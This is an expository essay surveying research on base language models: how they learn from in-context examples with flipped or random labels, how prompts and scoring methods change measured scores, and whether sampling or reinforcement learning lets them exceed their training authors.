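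They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples, and larger models did not do much better. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, while large models improved steadily as the number of examples grew. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with correct labels in ordinary words.

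GPT-3 could therefore learn a new mapping, although it couldn't follow a reversed one. These results are compatible because "0" and "1" have little ordinary meaning for the examples to overcome. Wei and colleagues also found that learning depended on model size when the labels were "foo" and "bar". On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but the version with 540 billion did much better.

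Pan and colleagues also explain why correct labels had seemed unimportant. Min and colleagues had mostly tested small models with few examples, where performance was only slightly better with correct labels than with random ones. The gap grew with model size.

However, the distinction between recognition and learning is less clear than it sounds. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches the pattern in the examples to something from pretraining. For example, a model that has read many tables with made-up codes could recognise another such table and fill in the code. On the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, all in-context learning selects among concepts the model already has. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proving that a model trained on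 a mixture of tasks can pick up a task efficiently from a prompt, mainly by identifying it.

### Which results hold in newer models

Showing the set of possible labels still has a strong effect. Liu, who found that examples all labelled "cat" stop base models from answering "dog", also tried five nonsense words as labels. Four recent models gave these words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu takes this as evidence against the Bayesian account, since nonsense labels identify no familiar concept. But if every label so far is a nonsense word such as "foo" or "vex", the next one probably will be too, so any good predictor should give these words a high probability.

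The claim that random labels do little harm is less well supported. When Liu asked models to choose between dog, cat, bird and fish, random labels lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 78% to 73%, but Pythia-1B's from 78% to 46%. Part of this loss may come from labels missing from the prompt. If each of the eight labels in a prompt was an independent random choice, "dog" was missing from about one prompt in ten, and leaving it out greatly lowers the probability the model gives it.

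Small models still have trouble with flipped labels, at least when the labels have a strong ordinary meaning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually predicted flipped labels less well than ordinary ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, most of them post-trained. After correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled short film reviews with 92.5% accuracy. After eight flipped examples, it followed the flipped rule on 52.6% of reviews and the usual rule on 47.4%. The flipped examples changed its behaviour a great deal, but it didn't apply the new rule consistently.

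Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override what labels mean, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. The rate is no evidence for this, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored models against the flipped answers instead. It found that even models with about 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks where the answer depends on the text provided, so the size a model needs evidently depends on the task.

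*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) also provides newer evidence that base models learn from examples as well as recognise tasks. It replaced some of the words in the inputs, either with a consistent code, in which "school" might become "apple" every time, or at random, which left no code to learn. With 20 examples, four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better with the consistent code in 13 of 16 comparisons, by up to 9.5 points. After 50 examples of Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.6% with the consistent code and 72.5% with random replacements.

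The models may not have deciphered the substituted words. If "today" always replaces "love", a model can learn that "today" tends to appear in positive reviews without working out the original word. That would still be learning from the examples. But the benefit was no larger in a model with 70 billion parameters, which doesn't fit the earlier finding that task learning grows with model size.

This ability also has limits. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) gave base and post-trained models strings of letters in which a 0 or 1 followed each letter according to a simple hidden rule, such as whether the number of a's so far was even. They drew the rules at random, so most were probably unfamiliar to the models. The models did worse than a program that finds earlier occurrences of the last few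 symbols and copies what came next. Transformers trained on such strings learn the rules from a prompt, so the weakness seems to come from what ordinary pretraining teaches rather than from the network's design.

Task recognition and task learning depend partly on different components of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) studied Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Some attention heads made all the candidate labels more likely, while others favoured the correct label over the other candidates. Switching off each group had a separate effect. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with more competition between them are worse at in-context learning.

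### Did PaLM continue the list or attempt the task?

When PaLM followed flipped labels, it inferred what the document required and produced it. This can be read as continuation, where PaLM predicted the next label in a list that uses the labels in reverse, or as an attempt, where it worked out the rule in the examples and applied it to a new case, as a person told to follow them would.

The results with flipped labels are evidence against the stronger view that a base model tries to give the true answer whatever the document looks like. Small models gave more true answers than large ones in these tests, but probably because they were worse at picking up the flipped pattern.

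If the task is whatever the examples show, a model that attempts the task and one that only continues the document should give the same answers for any consistent set of examples. Random labels distinguish the two better because there is no rule to follow. A model that predicts the document well should spread its probability almost evenly over the labels, while a model trying to classify the inputs correctly should stay confident.

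Liu's four-way test gives some evidence on this. Random labels lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.82 to 0.31 in Qwen3-8B, close to the 0.25 that an even spread would give, but only from 0.56 to 0.46 in Llama-3.2-1B. The larger model therefore behaved more as if it were predicting the list, though the two models differ in family as well as size. A model attempting the task might also lose confidence, because random labels make the task less clear.

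## How much does the prompt change a base model's measured ability?

Changing the prompt can change a base model's score on the same questions by tens of percentage points. Some of the change comes from how testers turn the model's probabilities into a score, and some from the kind of text the prompt makes likely to come next.

### From probabilities to a score

Testers can let a base model write an answer and grade the text, as OpenAI did with Codex, or they can compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer in a fixed list. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes three layouts for comparing answers. In the cloze layout, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester calculates the probability of each answer as a continuation. In the multiple-choice layout, the prompt lists the answers with letters, and the most probable letter counts as the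 model's choice. A hybrid layout lists the answers without letters and scores their full text.

The order of the answers can't affect a cloze score, because the model sees each answer on its own, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. But answers differ in length and in how common their words are, so the tester has to decide how to compare them. Three common scores are

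sum: log P(answer | question)

mean: log P(answer | question) ÷ number of tokens in the answer

corrected for commonness: log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral text)

The sum and the mean can disagree when answers differ in length, such as a bug and a longer fix. Suppose a model is asked which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and it gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.3, "carbon" 0.25, and "dioxide" after "carbon" 0.98. The model is wrong by the sum, because the total probability of "carbon dioxide" is 0.245, less than the 0.3 for "oxygen", but it is right by the mean, because "carbon dioxide" averages 0.49 per token.

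Comparing answers also doesn't show whether the model would have answered at all. Suppose a base model reads "What is the capital of France?" and gives "Paris" a probability of 2%, "Lyon" 0.1%, and nearly all the rest to further quiz questions. It gets full marks in the cloze layout because "Paris" is more likely than "Lyon", but it almost always fails if it has to write the answer. A bare question is therefore a poor test of a base model, so testers usually put a few solved examples first to make an answer the likely next text. Even the cloze layout can be difficult for base models without examples, according to *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages.

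Cloze scoring therefore deals with outputs that aren't answers, which are one part of the problem Chan and colleagues raised, but not with imitated errors. Given the forum thread about summer, a good predictor would assign the popular wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one, and the tester would record a mistake.

The two methods can also rank models differently. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pretraining, warns that this happens with models trained on a lot of question-and-answer text, and recommends reporting both scores. *Global PIQA* scores base models by the cloze method and post-trained models by their written answers. Any gap between a base model and its post-trained version on that test therefore reflects both the post-training and the change in scoring method.

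When a model writes out its answer, its measured accuracy also depends on the grading program. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small post-trained models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy was 14% when the program accepted an answer only if the text, or its last line, began with the right letter. It rose to 76% when they searched the same outputs for phrases such as "the correct answer is".

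### The choice, order and format of examples

Researchers noticed soon after GPT-3's release that few-shot scores were unstable. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 models a few labelled film reviews and asked for the sentiment of another. Accuracy ranged from 54%, close to guessing, to 93%, depending on the order of the examples. The models were biased towards labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and towards words that are common in general.

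The models could often tell good reviews from bad ones, but the order of the examples pushed their answers towards one label. Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the review with "N/A" and recording the probability of each label. Correcting for it improved accuracy by up to 30 points, so much of the variation was response bias, as in the base models that answered "False" to nearly every statement.

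*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) found the same instability in models of every size tested. An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so testers couldn't reuse a good order across models.

Even the punctuation around the examples in a prompt can change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the format of few-shot prompts without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B changed by up to 76 points. A change that large was not typical, but larger models, more examples and instruction training did not remove the sensitivity.

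These models are old, and much of the newer work tests only post-trained ones. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the examples. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, varied by 16 to 29 points in four open models. GPT-4o scored 79% when the character was "@" and 33% when it was "?". By choosing the character, the researchers could make any of the models they compared rank first. Telling the models what the separator was usually helped. It raised the largest Llama model's score on a common-sense test from 52% to 78%, so part of the difficulty was working out where one example ended and the next began.

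Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction instead. When they put it before a short text rather than next to the request for an answer, accuracy at classifying news stories and film reviews fell by 6 to 47 points in all five models. The same change made little difference to accuracy on exam questions. They suggest that separating a short text from its instruction makes it unclear whether the text should be classified or continued. They did not test this, but two of the models scored 43% and 49% on film reviews, where choosing a label at random would give about 50%, so some of the outputs may not have been labels. If the explanation is right, even post-trained models sometimes continue text they were asked to classify.

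The most useful evidence on current base models comes from *No Second Run*, in which developers tested their model on HumanEval, the programming exercises used with Codex, using several prompts. One prompt gave three solved examples and then a bare function to continue. Others gave an instruction, with or without the start of the function already written. The scores differed, and the prompt that worked best changed during training. A developer who used only one of these prompts could therefore mistake a change in how the model responds to it for a change in the model's programming ability.

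### A comparison with people that a prompt reversed

Lampinen (2022), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, shows how a poor prompt can lead to a wrong conclusion about ability. The study is about sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The farmers that the teacher near the trees knows sing." A reader has to match "knows" with "teacher", despite the plural "trees" between them, and "sing" with "farmers".

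Lakretz and colleagues had earlier compared people with transformers on such sentences. The transformers were nearly perfect when the inner subject and verb were close together. When a phrase like "near the trees" separated the two, the models chose the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time. People did better, and the researchers concluded that transformers could not handle this kind of nesting the way people do.

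Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions and training before the test, while the models had received only the test sentences. To make the comparison fairer, Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model from DeepMind, a short prompt of example sentences, which was still much less material than the people's training. With this prompt, Chinchilla consistently did better than the people had, and it handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human results suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them.

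The examples can't have taught the model much grammar, because they were only a few sentences and it had already been trained on a large part of the web. The people had been given examples too. Lampinen also distinguishes two uses of such tests. Researchers who treat a language model as a theory of how people process sentences may have good reason to test it without examples. But for measuring what a general-purpose model can do, the prompt is a necessary part of the test, because the model was trained on many kinds of text and has to infer which kind it is processing.

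The transformers' errors without a prompt were probably not imitations of published writing, which seldom gets such verbs wrong more than half the time. So although the prompt greatly improved the result, this case provides little evidence about whether base models match the quality of a document. Testing that requires a prompt that changes what the model can infer about the author without changing the task.

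### Naming the source of a text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document and trained the model to predict only the document. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them.

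They then put a website's name in front of test questions, with no solved examples. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and the other was Fact Monster, a trivia site. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | 4chan | No website | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 66.7 | 69.6 | 70.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 41.1 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
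| CommonsenseQA | 53.6 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 47.8 | 48.4 | 52.4 |

The model did worst with 4chan and best with Fact Monster on all four tests, and the average difference was about five points. Each test had at most 1,000 questions, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the 7.3-point difference on CommonsenseQA is less likely to be.

The effect of a website's name bears on the continuation reading more directly than the effects of punctuation do. A strange separator could make the examples hard to read, so a model might do badly even if it was trying to answer. A website's name doesn't make the question easier to read or hint at the answer, but it does indicate who is likely to be writing. The continuation reading predicts that a textbook heading will improve answers for this reason. It also predicts that results with no name will fall between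 those for better and worse sources, since the model has to average over many possible sources.

However, Fact Monster differs from 4chan in subject and layout as well as in reliability. Its pages probably contain many short questions with answers, so its name may have helped the way solved examples do, by making an answer the likely next text. A better comparison would use two question-and-answer sites on the same subjects, one accurate and one full of mistakes. The effect is also modest, since the model still answered two thirds of the easier science questions correctly with 4chan's name in front of them.

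The names also had little effect on the test scores of a model that had not been trained with them. Gao and colleagues gave each of ten tests a suitable website name, sometimes an invented one, and five solved examples. With the names, the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 for the model trained with names and from 55.7 to 55.8 for an ordinary model. Yet putting Wikipedia's name first made both models write less offensive text, so the ordinary model had evidently learned something about how Wikipedia is written. The names may have barely changed the test scores because the five examples already showed both models what kind of document they were reading.

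A name can be useful in training even if it is meaningless. When the researchers replaced each website's name with a random string, the trained model scored 56.7 again. They conclude that the names help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model can learn from such groups without labels showing which are reliable, although it may infer that from their contents.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, used a more explicit signal. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, each with a different kind of label. One model's labels were scores from 0 to 5 that another program had assigned for educational value. Writing "Quality Score: 5" before the test questions raised that model's average only from 46.6 to 47.0. A suitable web address raised the average from 47.8 to 48.3 for the model trained with addresses, and a label for topic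 and page type raised it from 46.7 to 47.5 for the model trained with those labels.

The quality score had the smallest effect, although one might expect it to have the largest if base models closely matched the quality of their documents. But the score measures educational value, not accuracy, and a clear lesson can contain errors. The collection had also excluded pages with low scores, so the model had seen few of them. A prompt with a low score would have been more informative, because the continuation reading predicts that it should make the answers worse.

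These results resemble the small, inconsistent effect of describing a "masterful French translator" to GPT-3. Signals of quality can change a base model's answers, but the changes measured so far are much smaller than those from planting bugs in Codex's prompts or flipping labels. One likely reason is that wrong examples show the model exactly what kind of error to make, while a website's name indicates only that errors are somewhat more common there.

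### Unstable scores during pretraining

Developers need to test a base model during training to decide which data to use and when to stop. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian et al., 2025) describes two problems with these tests. Scores on some of them rise and fall almost at random as training continues, because a model early in training can't yet follow the instructions. Base models also rank differently from the post-trained models made from them. Llama-3.1-70B had the best score of six post-trained Llama models on a set of maths tests, but its base version did poorly.

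To address this, they make the test look more like the text that base models learn from. For written answers, they replace instructions with a few worked examples that plainly label each question "Problem:" and each answer "Solution:". They also stop the model as soon as it writes "Problem:" again, because base models often finish an answer and then invent another exercise, whose answer a grading program might mistake for the real one. For multiple-choice questions, they drop the list of letters and use the cloze layout, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to "The capital of China is Beijing" and "The capital of China is Shanghai".

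To measure stability, Luan and colleagues compared every pair of checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) and counted how often the later one had the higher score. Kendall's rank correlation expresses the result as

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ all pairs

It is 1 if the score always rises and about 0 if it changes at random. They calculated it for two models of their own, with one and two billion parameters:

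| Test | 1 billion, usual method | 1 billion, BOSE | 2 billion, usual method | 2 billion, BOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollegeMath | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Minerva Math | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| MMLU | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Average of nine tests | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

On average, the smaller model's later checkpoint won in about 78% of pairs, up from 71%. The largest gains came from dropping the answer letters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Minerva Math became less stable, perhaps because it was too difficult for models of this size under any prompt.

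A stable score isn't necessarily valid, because scores on a test of how well a model predicts common phrases would also rise steadily during training. Stability is useful evidence only if the ability being measured really does improve from one checkpoint to the next, and Luan and colleagues assume that it does.

*No Second Run* avoids some of this difficulty by training each checkpoint further on the same set of solved problems, twice through for earlier checkpoints and once for later ones. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, the base model's average score hardly changed, while the score after further training rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Further training also changed the ranking of the checkpoints. The rank correlation between scores before and after it was 0.80 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for 10 later ones.

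Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since the developers did not repeat the further training for any checkpoint and used different tests before and after it. But the steady rise suggests that pretraining was still adding something that the base model's ordinary scores didn't show. The model could have gained an ability that the prompts didn't bring out, or become better at learning from the solved problems.

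### One prompt for every model or the best prompt for each?

There are good reasons to give every model the same prompt, especially when comparing versions of the same model. The tester can't favour one model by working harder on its prompt, other researchers can repeat the test, and the score shows what a user would get without searching for a better prompt.

The same prompt isn't an equally good test of different models. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another. For example, Liu and colleagues found that the maths versions of Qwen2.5 did better with the bare question than inside a chat template. The models' average score was also about 60% higher, in relative terms, with no template than with the customary four solved examples. A tester who used four examples for every model would have seriously underestimated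 these ones. Someone who then trained them further in that format might also credit the training with an ability that the base models already had.

Choosing the best prompt for each model avoids this mistake but creates others. In *No Second Run*, the developers tried several prompts on Google's Gemma 4 and reported its best score on each test, because its results depended heavily on the prompt. They ran the other models only with the default settings. Gemma still had the lowest average of the seven models, but this uneven treatment makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

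The best of several scores is also biased upwards. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% with each of ten prompts, and a tester uses a new set of 500 questions for each. Chance alone will make the scores vary by about 2.2 points (one standard deviation), and the highest of the ten will be about 63.4% on average. The bias is usually smaller when every prompt uses the same questions, because the scores then rise and fall together. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. However, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that choosing a single template by its validation scores gave no stable gains across models on the final test, so searching for the best prompt may not always improve results.

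A sensible compromise is to fix a small set of prompts in advance and take each model's best result. The test suite that Gao and colleagues used, for example, scores each task in both the cloze and the multiple-choice layout and keeps the higher score. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) also reports every model's results in both layouts. Taking the best result is a fairer measure of what a base model can do than using a single prompt, provided every model gets the same number of tries.

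Once the tester has allowed for chance and for questions that appeared in the training data, the resulting score is a lower bound on the model's ability under the stated prompt, scoring method and sampling settings. The bound covers only what the scoring method measures. A cloze score of 60% means the model preferred the right answer to the listed alternatives on 60% of the questions, but it might not write the right answer that often. A better prompt, or sampling many answers to each question, can raise the bound. The score can't show what the model is unable to do, but inability becomes a more likely explanation each time a prompt that works for similar models fails.

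## Can a base model do better than the authors it learned from?

A base model can do better than any author it learned from if the authors make different mistakes and the software picks the model's most probable answer. The view that base models only continue documents seems to rule this out, because a model that perfectly predicted what people write would write as badly as they do.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this cap. They assume that a group of authors all face the same questions, that each author is equally likely to have written any given answer, and that the model learns the resulting distribution perfectly. The model's probability for each answer is then the average of the authors' probabilities. At temperature one, its expected score is the average of their expected scores, which can't be higher than the best author's.

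Real authors don't fit these assumptions well. Chemists write most of the chemistry and historians most of the history, so a model that predicts both well could beat any one of them across the two subjects, even at temperature one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They also describe skill denoising, which removes authors' errors, and skill generalization, which extends their skills to new cases. The proof also assumes that author and model face the same problem, which isn't true of the list of products, because only the model has to factor them.

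### A vote among three authors

Denoising can exceed the cap even when all the assumptions hold. Suppose three chess players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite mistake, which is different for each player. A perfect predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. At temperature zero, it therefore always plays the best move, which each player finds only 40% of the time.

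If all three players have the same favourite mistake, that mistake has a probability of 0.6, and lowering the temperature makes the model worse. The figures show how often each finds the best move:

| Players' mistakes | Each player | Model, temperature 1 | Model, temperature 0.5 | Model, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 40% | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| All the same | 40% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

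Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote. It also helps when the data comes from a single author whose mistakes are random, or from several specialists. If each player is perfect in one of the game's three phases and guesses among four moves in the other two, each finds the best move half the time, but the vote finds it in every phase.

### Chess models trained on weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games between people on the website Lichess. They trained three 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the next character in game records. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training records did not include the ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

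At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from.

Lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions and little elsewhere. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, it raised Stockfish's average estimate of the chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but the gain was more than five percentage points in some positions. This fits the voting argument, since weak players often play reasonable moves until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

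The researchers suggest that the third model failed because its sources were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but random errors alone don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less in the stronger group's games. But the comparison leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat, and the researchers didn't vary the diversity of the players separately from their strength. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a network this small can't play much above 1500.

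This experiment is consistent with the view that base models only continue documents. The models learned to predict weak players, and sampling at a low temperature picked the moves those players most often agreed on. Lowering the temperature changed nothing inside the model, unlike adding the chess skill direction. Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

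### Solutions that appear only sometimes

A model may also produce correct answers that are far from being its most probable ones. To find them, researchers sample many answers and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k samples is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) reports that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. One problem is to write a function that undoes a simple letter-shuffling code. Codex gets it right in about one sample in 200, so 100 samples will include a correct function 39% of the time.

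The best temperature depends on the number of samples. For a mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature gives more varied answers, which helps with 100 samples because only one has to be right.

Pass@k assumes that tests are available to find the correct answer among the 100. Without tests, one can pick the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, but the model's own probabilities were a poor guide to which of its programs worked. For a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, picking this way raised the score from 37.7% to 44.5%, while picking with the tests raised it to 77.5%. For ordinary Codex, picking the sample with the highest total probability could be slightly worse than picking at random.

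### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained models could solve problems that their base models couldn't. The table follows one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, through this training, with scores on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and MATH500, a set of competition problems:

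| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | MATH500, 1 sample | MATH500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training greatly improved the model's first answers, but by the end of training it solved fewer problems in 256 tries than the base model had. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and tests. On AIME 2024, a high-school maths contest with 30 problems, a base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They conclude that this training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Their tests on code and images started from models that already had some post-training, so only the maths results are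 about base models. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirms the pattern in two smaller Qwen2.5 models.

The main objection is that a base model sampled many times may reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the base model had solved. After removing problems that seemed easy to guess, they found at least one correct chain of reasoning for five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case.

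But a solution they print as an example of correct reasoning contains two mistakes. The problem lists four items and asks how many residents of a town own all of them. The base model adds up the owners and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel out, so its answer, 73, is correct. The final method is sound, so the answer isn't a pure guess, but the example shows how luck can raise the score.

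*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 samples. It had little or no advantage on three other maths tests. The checking model makes mistakes, although the researchers ran it several times on each solution and reviewed some of its verdicts by hand.

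*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting only problems that a model solves in at least a fixed share of its samples. This removes most lucky guesses, but a high threshold also removes the rare correct solutions that repeated sampling is meant to find.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in another way. They followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 samples and found that training made some of them solvable. This gain didn't show in the overall score because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, the 256-sample score rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

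This shows that a falling pass@k score can hide gains, but it doesn't show that the base model lacked the solutions. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on similar borderline problems, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a rare correct one.

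Both sides accept that base models can write correct solutions to many problems that they usually get wrong. Developers now use this in testing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes scoring hard problems by pass@k with no examples in the prompt, because examples can limit how long the model reasons.

### Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers

At low temperature, the vote happens one token at a time, which can give the wrong result. In the earlier example of three players who make different mistakes, the best move is the most probable, at 0.4. But if it begins with "Knight" and all three mistakes begin with "Queen", then "Queen" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word, so at temperature zero the model always makes a mistake.

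*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead raises the probability of each whole text to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the chess example, the best move's share becomes 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴), or 84%. A temperature of 1/4 applies the same power to each word's probability separately, which gives "Knight" only 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or 16%.

No computer can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution by repeated rewriting:

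1. The base model writes 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The program keeps the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)⁴ × q(old)] ÷ [p(old)⁴ × q(new)]). Otherwise it goes back to the old one.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another 192 tokens, and the rewriting starts again on the longer text.

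Here p is the base model's probability for the whole text, and q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. Including q corrects for versions that come up often only because of how the program rewrites. The procedure doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

The figures below are percentages of correct answers from a single final text. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and the reinforcement learning used only maths problems.

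| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened whole texts | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Sharpened whole texts | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
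| Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

Sharpening came close to reinforcement learning on maths and beat it on code, without any training. But lowering the temperature alone gave 60% to 80% of the improvement, and the full method generates about nine times as many tokens. The two models also had identical starting scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which is odd and may be a coincidence or an error.

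So for these models, more probable solutions tend to be better. This may not be true of base models trained on less question-and-answer text than Qwen2.5 probably was. The same procedure would make a model almost certain to give the popular wrong answer on the forum thread about summer.

### Reasoning behind a less probable first word

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found a case where the most probable answer is a poor choice. They gave base models a question after "Q:" and let them continue after "A:". They tried each of the ten most probable first tokens, rather than only the top one, and continued from each at temperature zero.

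One question asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, when every second glass costs 60% of that. Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60, and several of its alternative responses gave the same answer. One alternative that began with "We" worked through the calculation and reached the correct answer, $64. A majority vote would have chosen $60.

Wang and Zhou chose between the versions by how confident the model was in the tokens of the final answer, measured as the average gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens. For $64 the gap was 0.994, and for the original $60 it was 0.029. The table compares ways of choosing an answer from PaLM-2 Large, on 100 school maths problems from GSM8K and on questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year:

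| Method | GSM8K | Even or odd year |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at every step | 44% | 57% |
| Most probable of ten whole answers | 37% | 55% |
| Highest average log-probability of the ten | 51% | 57% |
| Most confident final answer of the ten | 72% | 95% |

On the full GSM8K test, choosing by confidence raised the score from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the instruction-tuned version's 67.8%. A vote over ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6%, because most of them also began with a direct answer.

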